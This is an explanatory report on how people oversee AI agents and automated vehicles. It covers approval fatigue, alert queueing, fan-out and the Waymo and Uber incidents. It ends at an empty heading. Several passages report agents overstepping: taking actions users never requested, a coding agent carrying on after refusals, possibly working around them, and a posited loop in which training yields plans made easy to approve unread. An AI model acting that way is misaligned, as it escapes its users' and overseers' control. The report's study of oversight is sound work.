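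Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may use manual approval for riskier work. The safety systems may also flag the two kinds of session at different rates, in which case the percentages would not show which mode has more harm overall. Anthropic also sells the product, and a model graded the sessions.

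Anthropic does not offer the classifier as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. It says auto mode is a substantial improvement for someone who had switched off every prompt, but arguably a step backwards for someone who examines each action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, whereas a careful user would know what she had agreed to.

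The same reasoning applies to payments. Before comparing a classifier with its operator, a company should measure how much the operator actually reads, rather than assume it is everything or nothing. If a missed error could ruin the company, a miss rate of 17% is too high, whatever the operator's miss rate is.

### The argument that agents weaken their own oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agent design degrades the oversight it depends on, and not only by tiring people with prompts. A user has to supervise the agent while pursuing her own goal. She has to follow plans, tool calls and written reasoning that arrive faster than she can read them, and the agent interrupts her with requests on its own schedule. Over months, she also does less of the work herself and loses some of the skill she needs to judge it (see "Intervening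 in time and keeping the skill to intervene").

Their most original point is that tired people's approvals could distort training. Developers may count an approval as a sign that the agent did well and train on it, but a tired person approves whatever reads smoothly. Training on these approvals could then produce agents whose plans are confident and easy to skim, which would make tired people even more likely to approve them.

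Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential loop but do not show that it has happened with any agent. It is plausible, because research they cite found that people preferred models that flattered them. The evidence for lasting damage to people's judgement is weaker than the evidence for lapses within a session. Some of the evidence for lasting damage comes from other kinds of work, such as writing essays with a language model, which one study examined by measuring brain activity. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, which slightly supports the opposite view, that people adapt.

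Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will learn to judge agents as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a document to evaluate, while an agent asks the operator to authorise an action in the middle of a plan she must keep in her head. The difference is real, but it depends on how the agent presents its requests. An operator who sees one payment beside its order and the supplier's account history has a task much closer to judging a document.

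They argue that better explanations and logs help, but no interface can fix a shift that is too long or a productivity target that rewards fast approval. For example, a payments company that paid its operator for each approved payment could encourage the operator to approve payments that should be rejected.

### Fewer requests

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. Mitchell and colleagues recommend setting fixed limits within which an agent may act alone, and automating any check that needs no judgement. At the payments company, software can compare an invoice total with the order, leaving the operator to decide whether an unusual invoice makes sense even when the totals match.

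Too many approval requests may do harm. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests. Dangerous actions got through more often when the system asked about every action than when it asked about fewer. The simulation used no data from real reviewers, and its result follows from the assumption that they tire, so it shows only that the idea is coherent. The company would have to find out how many requests its own operator can review reliably.

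An experiment shows that having fewer approval requests is not enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

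The standing rules cut requests from 18 to about 11 per person. But the people who set them blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, while those who decided every action blocked 60%. Most of the rules (81%) were "ask", which left the decision for later. When asked, the rule-setting group approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the other group. Perhaps setting rules made people feel protected. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setting group later than the rest, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

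Some of the approvals were probably not mistakes. In the group that decided every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68%. Yan's participants also faced only 18 requests, which gave them much less time to tire than someone who faces hundreds, so the study provides little evidence about the benefit of fewer requests in a long shift.

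Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. This is a risk when software reduces requests by learning from past answers and no longer asking about anything the operator has approved many times. If the payments operator approved 50 payments in a row without reading them, the software would stop asking her about similar payments, even though she had never checked any of them.

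### Requests that state consequences

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents damaged or exposed files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had chosen to approve everything automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. Prompts typically show the agent's proposed command but not its effect on the files. A short command that starts a script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

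A payment request can be uninformative in the same way. "Approve payment of $4,800 to Northern Paper?" is accurate but omits what the operator needs to decide. A better request would show that the agent added the receiving account this morning because of an email, that nobody has phoned the supplier, and that the bank may be unable to recall the payment after 2 pm. Salerno and colleagues likewise recommend showing whether an action can be reversed, and separating what the agent has permission to do from what the user intended.

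Clear wording helps people who read it, but it has limits. Yan gave every participant a plain-language description that included the data, recipient or amount involved, and people still approved many actions that no one had asked for.

The answers an operator can give to a request matter too. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on. He could not tell whether it was respecting his refusals or working around them. An agent whose payment request is refused might reasonably split the invoice in two and try again. The operator should be able to refuse either one payment or all payments to that account until she says otherwise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes another option, in Amazon's agent service, which lets a person change the details of an action before it runs. She could then correct a misplaced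 decimal point without sending the whole invoice back.

### Batches and plans

Batching replaces many small requests with one larger one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together, which makes related actions easier to judge. If Northern Paper has sent 12 invoices, the operator can verify the account number once and compare the amounts side by side. A duplicate is much easier to spot this way than in 12 separate requests spread over the day.

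*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask even earlier, seeking one decision on an overall plan instead of one for each step. Claude Code's users push back on plans far more often than on single commands, so reviewing plans may be the best use of their attention. But an agent can depart from its plan, and Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to assume it will follow the plan. Software therefore has to compare the agent's actions with the approved plan and ask again when they differ.

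A careless click can also do more harm when it approves a whole batch. If one button approved 200 unrelated payments, the operator would be about as likely to catch the wrong ones as if she had approved each at a glance. Batches should contain payments that she can check against the same evidence, and the screen should list anything unusual separately. She should also review batches as the work proceeds, before it is finished. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming once at the end, because one early mistake can spoil everything after it.

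### Actions that never go through automatically

Some actions should always wait for a person, however good the classifier or the standing rules are. In Anthropic's auto mode, the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own prohibitions, which apply even if a user asks for the action. Software practitioners set similar limits. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative rights.

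Yan's results support setting firm rules rather than relying on good intentions. Participants set only 16 of their 140 rules to "never", but those 16 automatically stopped 31 unrequested actions, nearly a third of those the rule-setting group blocked.

The payments company's list already includes large payments and changes to bank details, and the first payment to any new account could be added. Each entry should include the required check, such as a call to the number already on file, because otherwise the operator can approve a dangerous request with the same click as any other.

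The list has to stay short. People will add an entry after every fraud or near miss, and few will volunteer to remove one. If the company adds ten kinds of payment in a year and each comes up 20 times a day, the operator faces 200 more requests a day, or ten hours of careful checks. The retirement step from alarm management applies here too, and anyone who proposes a new entry should have to say where the time to check it will come from.

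## How many AI systems one person can supervise

Every alert and approval request takes up part of the operator's eight-hour day, which limits how many AI systems one person can supervise. Suppose the payments company buys a competitor and wants to run a second payments agent for it, with the same operator watching both.

### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study how people control groups of robots call the number of systems one person can supervise the *fan-out*. It depends on *neglect time* (NT), which is how long a system can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* (IT), which is how long the operator spends on a system each time it needs attention.

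Suppose a warehouse robot can work alone for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of help. While it works alone, the operator can help nine other robots for three minutes each. She gets back to the first one just as it needs her again, so she can keep ten robots working. In general,

systems per person = NT ÷ IT + 1

The 1 stands for the robot she helped first. The right-hand side equals (NT + IT) ÷ IT, the length of a full cycle divided by the time she spends on the robot in that cycle. Each robot takes up 10% of her time, so ten robots take up all of it.

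The formula assumes that no robot has to wait. Cummings and colleagues, who studied people supervising several uncrewed aircraft, added *waiting time* (WT) to it. A vehicle waits when the operator is busy with another one, or when she has lost track of the situation and hasn't noticed that it needs attention.

systems per person = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each robot waits three minutes on average, the number of robots one operator can supervise falls from 10 to 5.5. This correction is rough because it counts waiting time as the operator's time, even though she is often helping another robot while one waits. Waiting time is also hard to know in advance because each robot the company adds makes the others wait longer.

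Neither version accounts for the quality of the operator's help. If she approves every request in two seconds, IT is very short and the fan-out is very high. Neglect time is also partly a choice, because it depends on how much harm the company will accept. The payments agent could run all day without attention if the company accepted ten wrong payments.

The company's first detector, which has 15% precision, produces 58.5 alerts in eight hours. A three-minute check covers only the documents, so suppose an alert takes six minutes on average because the operator also phones some suppliers. Suppose also that a colleague has taken over the large payments and the random checks. Alerts then take up 351 of the operator's 480 minutes, or 73%. At that rate she could supervise about 1.4 agents (1 / 0.73), so she cannot take on a second agent that produces as many alerts as the first.

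### How long an alert waits

This operator has more than two hours free each day, but alerts still have to wait for her because they arrive at uneven intervals. Three may come within five minutes, then none for half an hour.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait. Suppose that alerts arrive at random and independently of each other, and that the time each one takes also varies at random (in technical terms, both follow exponential distributions). If *b* is the share of time the operator is busy, then

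average wait = time per alert × b ÷ (1 − b)

For the payments operator, the average wait is 6 × 0.73 ÷ 0.27, or about 16 minutes. If every alert took exactly six minutes, it would be half as long.

| Alerts in eight hours | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 58.5 | 73% | 16 minutes |
| 64 | 80% | 24 minutes |
| 72 | 90% | 54 minutes |
| 76 | 95% | 1 hour 54 minutes |

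The time alerts wait grows much faster than the number of alerts. Going from 58.5 to 72 alerts a day adds less than a quarter to the operator's work but more than triples the wait. If a manager sees that the operator is free 27% of the time and fills that time with other work, alerts will wait far longer.

Some alerts wait much longer than the average. If the agent holds each payment for an hour, the operator will not have finished with about 7% of the alerts when the hour ends. That is four alerts a day, and about three wrong payments a week would leave before she had dealt with them. (The formula describes a queue that has been running for a long time. Hers starts empty each morning, so she would do somewhat better.)

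If alerts double to 117 a day, she receives 14.6 an hour but can handle only ten. By the end of the day, 37 alerts are waiting, which is nearly four hours' work.

A second operator would solve this, but the wait depends on how the two divide the alerts. The average is 16 minutes again if each has a separate queue of 58.5 alerts, but about seven minutes if both take alerts from one shared queue, because then neither is idle while alerts wait for the other. The software should still assign each alert to one person by name.

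### How busy an operator should be

People also perform worse when they work close to capacity. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested 42 US Navy personnel on a simulation in which one person redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles. The researchers suggested that performance declines once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time.

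That threshold comes from a single military simulation, so it is at best a starting point for other work. In the table, waits also become long at around that point. Giving an operator almost nothing to do is also risky, because she is then watching for rare events, as Mackworth's radar operators were.

The payments operator is busy 73% of the time, slightly above the threshold. The company could hire someone, but a better detector would help more. If the detector flagged only 0.5% of correct payments, each agent would produce about 14 alerts a day and take up 17.5% of her time. She could then supervise four such agents and be busy 70% of the time.

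This calculation holds only if the four agents have problems at different times. If they run on the same model and its developer releases a bad update, all four may start producing alerts on the same morning.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, was running a robotaxi service there. Its cars drive themselves, but when a car meets an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a *remote assistant*, a person in an operations centre who answers it or suggests a path.

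According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally send a person a confirmation request. On the day of a power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but confirmation requests spiked and the people answering them fell behind. Some of the delays added to congestion on already jammed streets. As the outage continued, Waymo paused service in the area, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

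The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) summarised the consequences after a city hearing on 2 March 2026. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand, and first responders moved at least two of them. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The authority also says that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. This figure may be too high, because it is about half of the 3,000 cars that Waymo reported for its whole fleet two months later.

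At the hearing, Waymo apologised and said the surge in requests had delayed its responses to the cars and to first responders calling its telephone line. City officials complained that Waymo had once taken almost an hour to respond to them.

The queueing formula would not have predicted any of this, because it assumes that requests are independent. On an ordinary day they nearly are, since the roadworks that confuse one car have nothing to do with the double-parked lorry that blocks another. Independent requests also become steadier as a fleet grows. The hourly number typically varies by about 10% for a fleet that averages 100 requests an hour, and by about 1% for one that averages 10,000. A large fleet would therefore need very few spare staff for its size if requests were always independent. But when the power fails, hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at the same time, and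 the surge is larger in a larger fleet.

Waymo has not published the number of requests, but the day's total may not have been the main problem. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty in February 2026. If each of the 7,000 crossings had produced one request and each answer had taken 30 seconds, that many assistants could have answered them all in 50 minutes. So the requests must have arrived very close together, or the assistants must have spent much of their time on harder cases, such as cars that were already stuck.

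In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that poor handling of requests may have been another cause. He has seen companies across the industry handle requests badly once there are more than their staff can answer. If a company sorts, queues and reassigns requests poorly, delays can grow beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. Pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. "First come, first served" is a bad rule in that situation, because answering a car's request achieves nothing if the car in front still can't move. Smith thinks this is hard to fix in a system that treats each car as independent.

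His other two possible explanations are that the cars lost their wireless connection and that they rejected everything the assistants suggested. Waymo's description of a backlog supports the queueing explanation for at least some of the delays but doesn't rule out the others.

The confirmation rule was left over from Waymo's early deployment, when the company introduced it as a precaution, and it had worked in smaller outages. With a few dozen cars, such a rule takes a few minutes of someone's time. The number of requests grows with the fleet, but nobody has a reason to reconsider the rule until something goes wrong. The payments company might have a similar rule from its first month, when the agent made 50 payments a day and someone wanted to see every invoice with a new layout.

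Waymo mainly responded by reducing the number of requests its cars make. It began giving them information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also told the hearing that it had created a system for prioritizing problems and had given its hotline staff more training. Asking less often is a sensible response to overload, but it also removes a check. Nobody outside Waymo can tell how useful that check was, because the company does not publish how often an assistant's answer changes what a car does.

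Hiring more people would not have been a practical alternative. If the payments company's largest supplier changed its invoice layout and the detector raised 60 alerts in ten minutes, one operator would need six hours to clear them at six minutes each. Clearing them within half an hour would take 12 operators, most of whom would have nothing to do on other days. Grouping the alerts, as process plants do, and holding that supplier's payments would cost far less.

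### What seven companies told the Senate

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistants to seven American companies that run self-driving vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

The companies gave different reasons for not disclosing how often their vehicles request remote help. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says only that the frequency varies and that Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, is confident in its procedures. May Mobility said that its rate keeps changing and that companies measure it differently, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo called the information a trade secret and said that a raw count of requests means little because its cars resolve the vast majority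 of their questions before a person answers. Motional came closest to giving a figure. It said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, which shows how the mix of requests changed but not how many there are.

Markey's office argues that frequent requests for human help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. They may, but a car that often requests help isn't necessarily less safe than one that proceeds without it in unclear situations. Waymo is right that a raw count of requests is hard to interpret, but that is a reason to publish better measures, such as the number of requests per thousand miles that a person actually answers and how long the slowest 1% of requests take to be answered during the busiest hour. The second measure would have shown whether Waymo was prepared for a blackout.

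Waymo did publish its staffing. *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. The assistants respond to requests from cars rather than each watching 43 of them. Software assigns each request to a free assistant who is certified for that kind of question. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the assistant then returns to the pool. In effect, Waymo uses the shared queue that gave the payments operators their shorter wait.

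The ratio is also a poor measure of workload. If each answer took 30 seconds, an assistant who was busy 70% of the time could handle 84 requests an hour, or about two for each car. Waymo kept the actual rate confidential, so its cars may send requests that often or only once a day. Some of the 70 assistants also belong to a specialist team that responds to collisions and deals with the police, so they are not always available for simple questions. At the San Francisco hearing two weeks later, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although it had already published both totals. The more important number would be how many assistants were free to help the cars in San Francisco that evening.

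The replies also show how many employees it takes to keep one assistant on duty. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, plus half an hour for lunch, which leaves 6 hours 55 minutes of active work in a day of 8 hours 15 minutes. If each assistant worked five such shifts a week, covering one position around the clock would take nearly five people, before allowing for holidays and illness. Aurora, which operates around the clock, uses 12-hour shifts with breaks, which requires fewer people but means each has to stay alert for longer.

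The most useful idea in the letters is Zoox's. It monitors how busy its assistants are, and when they have too much to do, it can call in more staff, move work to another centre, or reduce the number of robotaxis available to customers. If a shared cause overloads every centre at once, only reducing the number of robotaxis is certain to help. The payments company could likewise limit new work by having the agent stop proposing payments whenever more than ten alerts are waiting, though some suppliers would then be paid a day late.

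Several of the companies said their vehicles can reach a safe stop without an answer from a person (see "Intervening in time and keeping the skill to intervene"). During the blackout, some cars waited in traffic instead.

### The wrong answer about a school bus

An assistant's fast answer is useful only if it is correct. The companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from an assistant, but his office pointed to a case in which a Waymo car had followed such advice.

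*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case in Austin, Texas. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. Nobody crashed, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

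Markey's office asks whether the assistant held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither explanation seems likely. Waymo's assistants without US licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres, and the bus's stop arms were still out when the car drove past. A misreading of the image, or a hurried glance at it, would fit the facts better, but the NTSB's preliminary report does not explain how the mistake happened. Waymo told Markey that it measures assistants by both correctness and handling time. Shorter handling times let each assistant supervise more cars, but any company that rewards them needs to check that accuracy does not fall.

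A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors show a cyclist in the way, but it is much harder for it to reject an answer it requested because it was unsure. In this case the car was right to stop, and the human check then made the outcome worse.

A wrong "no" put children at risk, while a wrong "yes" would have delayed an empty car by perhaps a minute. It would therefore make sense for the car to wait after a single "yes" but move only after two assistants have separately answered "no". The payments company could likewise require two separate approvals to change bank details but let one person refuse, since wrongly approving a change may lose the money and wrongly refusing one delays a payment.

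The January case was one of many. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator in December, describes a software fault: cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could drive on before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo said all affected cars had received an update by mid-November 2025.

When the NTSB opened its investigation, Waymo replied that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that its cars did better around school buses than human drivers. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's statement that human drivers had illegally passed school buses more than 10,000 times a year in the Austin school district. Waymo's cars had done so at least two dozen times there. But there are far more human drivers, so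 a fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

Later findings were less favourable to Waymo. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another case in Austin on 25 March 2026. In November, the regulator opened a formal review, covering 2,895 cars, of whether the update had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The review is not a finding of fault, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The regulator still has to establish what caused the later incidents. The number that involved an assistant's answer matters because changing the driving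 software alone may not prevent those.

### People who supervise many software agents

Programmers increasingly supervise several AI agents at once, and by the fan-out formula, the number they can handle varies widely with the task. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Claude Code's median stretch of work without a person was about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% of stretches exceeded 45 minutes by January 2026. A programmer who takes 45 seconds to read a result and reply can keep two agents busy on 45-second tasks. If each task runs for 45 minutes and then needs five minutes of her time, she can keep ten busy.

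The most detailed figures on this kind of work come from *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, a report on Anthropic's staff by the company's Anthropic Institute. The report draws on employment records, data on AI use, surveys and interviews with 17 employees, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working about six times as many hours as the employees, and in research the ratio was 19 to one. An agent can run overnight, so the research ratio does not mean that each researcher watches 19 agents at a time.

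The report also found that "meta-work", which means setting up, directing and supervising AI systems, rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* gives these figures as shares of interactive AI sessions. They don't show how much of the working day employees spend managing agents, but they suggest that supervision is becoming a larger part of people's AI sessions.

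In the same sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person, or about 48 minutes of every hour. If those 48 minutes count as interaction and waiting time, and the other 12 as working time, the second fan-out formula gives 12 ÷ 48 + 1, or 1.25 agents per person. These employees therefore seem to run far more agents than they can keep busy. Some of the waiting probably comes from sessions that people left open during lunch or overnight.

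For most programming this is a reasonable way to work. A coding agent can wait with little harm, so a programmer can start ten tasks and return to each one when it suits her. But a robotaxi that waits at a junction blocks the street, and a payment on a one-hour hold goes out when the hour ends. So a company would be wrong to copy the programmers' ratio for its payments, even if its alerts took no longer to handle.

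Programmers have a different problem because the work they must review accumulates. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process makes the next slowest part the bottleneck. If review took a fifth of the time needed for a change and agents did the rest instantly, programmers could produce at most five times as many changes unless they reviewed each one faster.

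Anthropic's output has reached about that level. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the number of *commits* (saved changes to code) per engineer rose by a factor of about 5.1. If engineers spent the same total time on review, each commit would get about a fifth as much attention as before. The real decline may be smaller, because commits may have become smaller and AI systems can do some of the reviewing. But a manager who looks only at output would see a fivefold improvement and miss any decline in review.

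A programmer supervising 20 agents may also see them all stop and ask for help within a minute if the server that runs everyone's tests goes down. She can ignore them until the server is back if they are working on drafts. But if one is halfway through changing a live payments database, she needs to find its request among the other 19. An agent with that kind of access should therefore have a separate queue and someone assigned to answer it.

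## Intervening in time and keeping the skill to intervene

An operator can receive the right alert, understand it correctly and still be too late. Her intervention prevents harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to harm

At the payments company, an alert waits 16 minutes on average and then takes six minutes to deal with, for a total of about 22 minutes. The agent holds each payment for an hour, which usually gives the operator enough time. If the company cut the hold to 15 minutes to please its suppliers, about half of her alerts would take longer than the hold to resolve.

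| Case | Time to harm | Can a person intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| A car at 45 mph approaches someone crossing the road | A few seconds | Only if she is already watching the road |
| A tool misses a bleed on a head scan | Minutes to hours, depending on the patient | Usually, if a doctor reads the scan soon enough |
| An agent proposes a wrong payment, with a one-hour hold | One hour | Usually |
| An agent deletes the supplier database | Less than a second | No |

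The scan doesn't change while the radiologist looks at it, so she rarely runs out of time on a single reading. But if the tool also sorts her queue and puts a scan at the bottom because it missed a bleed, she may not open that scan for three hours.

In the last case, extra staff and better alerts make no difference. The company has to act beforehand, by removing the agent's permission to delete or by keeping a database backup that the agent cannot reach.

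Limits on how fast an agent can act can also give people more time to intervene. Suppose a bad update makes the agent send a wrong payment every second, and the operator needs five minutes to notice and stop it. The agent will have sent 300 payments by then. If the software allowed only 40 payments in any ten minutes, about twice the normal rate, at most 40 would go out.

### How quickly drivers take over

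Most measurements of how long people need to intervene come from experiments with automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from the moment the car asked the driver to take over, or a hazard appeared, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average over 520 sets of results was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 45 mph travels about 55 metres. The averages for individual sets ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

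Holding a phone or another device added an average of 1.33 seconds to the time drivers needed to take over. Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over. They took longer when they had more time available, probably because they used it to check their mirrors or sit up properly. So a slow response isn't always a bad one, and some of the fastest responses involved dangerously hard braking or steering.

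Designing a car to give its driver 2.72 seconds' warning would be a mistake, because many people need longer than this average and crashes come from the slowest responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep. The averages also leave out participants who never reacted. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody could get hurt. Zhang and colleagues say that their results cannot show how much warning is safe.

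Even drivers who are watching the road may not act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports test-track experiments in which 76 people supervised a car with highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the car ahead left the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to avoid. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had also tried explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it, all of whom trusted the automation highly.

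These drivers had noticed the object but apparently didn't understand in time that they had to act. A camera tracking a driver's gaze would not have detected the problem. The payments operator could similarly look straight at a changed account number and assume the agent had already dealt with it.

Experiencing a failure may make people monitor automation more closely, but only briefly. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) studied people during three simulated drives in a car that let them do other things until they had to take over. Their trust fell immediately after the automation failed but later recovered fully. They watched the automation more closely when the failure began, and less closely again once it was over.

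### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and one operator sat in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

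| Seconds before impact | Uber's driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Was looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Was looking down |
| 1.2 | Determined that a collision was imminent and suppressed braking for one second | Was about to look up |
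| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control | Began to steer |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system had detected the woman in plenty of time but could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it treated her as a new object, either stationary or moving along the next lane. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators routinely encountered them.

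Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the system gave her no alert. If a collision was unavoidable by the end of that second, the system would not brake hard even to make the impact less severe.

Records from a streaming service showed that a television show was playing on the operator's phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times in total. The NTSB points out that people get worse at detecting automation failures as those failures become rarer.

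The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers in urgent situations took 2.25 seconds on average to respond. An attentive operator would therefore probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity, as the NTSB concludes, but with little time to spare.

An automatic brake needs far less time. The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which Uber had switched off whenever its system was driving. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact. That might have been too late for this operator, who had taken three seconds to respond to an alert earlier in the trip. The emergency brake came on 1.4 seconds before impact, yet it prevented the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the woman's movements and cut the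 speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but an independent closed-course test with a dummy also found that the brake either prevented the impact or greatly reduced the speed.

Uber had a reason for each decision that removed a safeguard. It switched off Volvo's systems because their radar could interfere with Uber's and because the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. About five months before the crash, after a new tablet had made it easier to record events, Uber went from two operators per car to one so that it could run more cars. It had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, even though the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in the year before the crash. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's video.

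These decisions left one person as the only safeguard against a failure that Uber should have expected. The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues that blame should take account of what a driver is able to do, since long periods of supervision make it harder to respond to the unexpected. That argument only partly excuses an operator who was streaming a show, but it does apply to Uber, which relied on her attention without checking that she was paying attention.

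When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had restored the second operator, removed the braking delay and left Volvo's safety systems on. A new camera system alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber also reduced the top speed from 45 to 25 mph, which gave people and software 1.8 times as long to respond to an obstacle at the same distance.

### Ways to intervene

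Operators can do more than press a stop button, and each kind of intervention has its own risks.

| Intervention | Example from the payments company | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Fix a misplaced decimal point in one payment | The agent makes the same error in the next one |
| Pause | Hold every payment while someone investigates | Suppliers wait, and some payments miss their deadlines |
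| Stop | Shut the agent down | The agent leaves work half finished |
| Undo | Ask the bank to recall a payment | The recipient has already moved the money |
| Take over | Prepare payments by hand | Too few people remember how |

If the operator doesn't know what is wrong, pausing is usually the best first step because it gives her time and loses little. She can correct a single payment if she is sure the problem affects only that one.

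Stopping can be dangerous when the system is in the middle of something. A car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash, and the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco blocked emergency vehicles. A diabetic whose insulin pump shuts down still needs insulin. If the payments agent is stopped after sending 300 of 600 payments but before recording them, it may send those 300 again when someone restarts it. The stop button should let the agent finish and record the payment it is working on before it shuts down, and each payment should have a unique number so that the bank can reject a duplicate.

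### What happens when nobody responds

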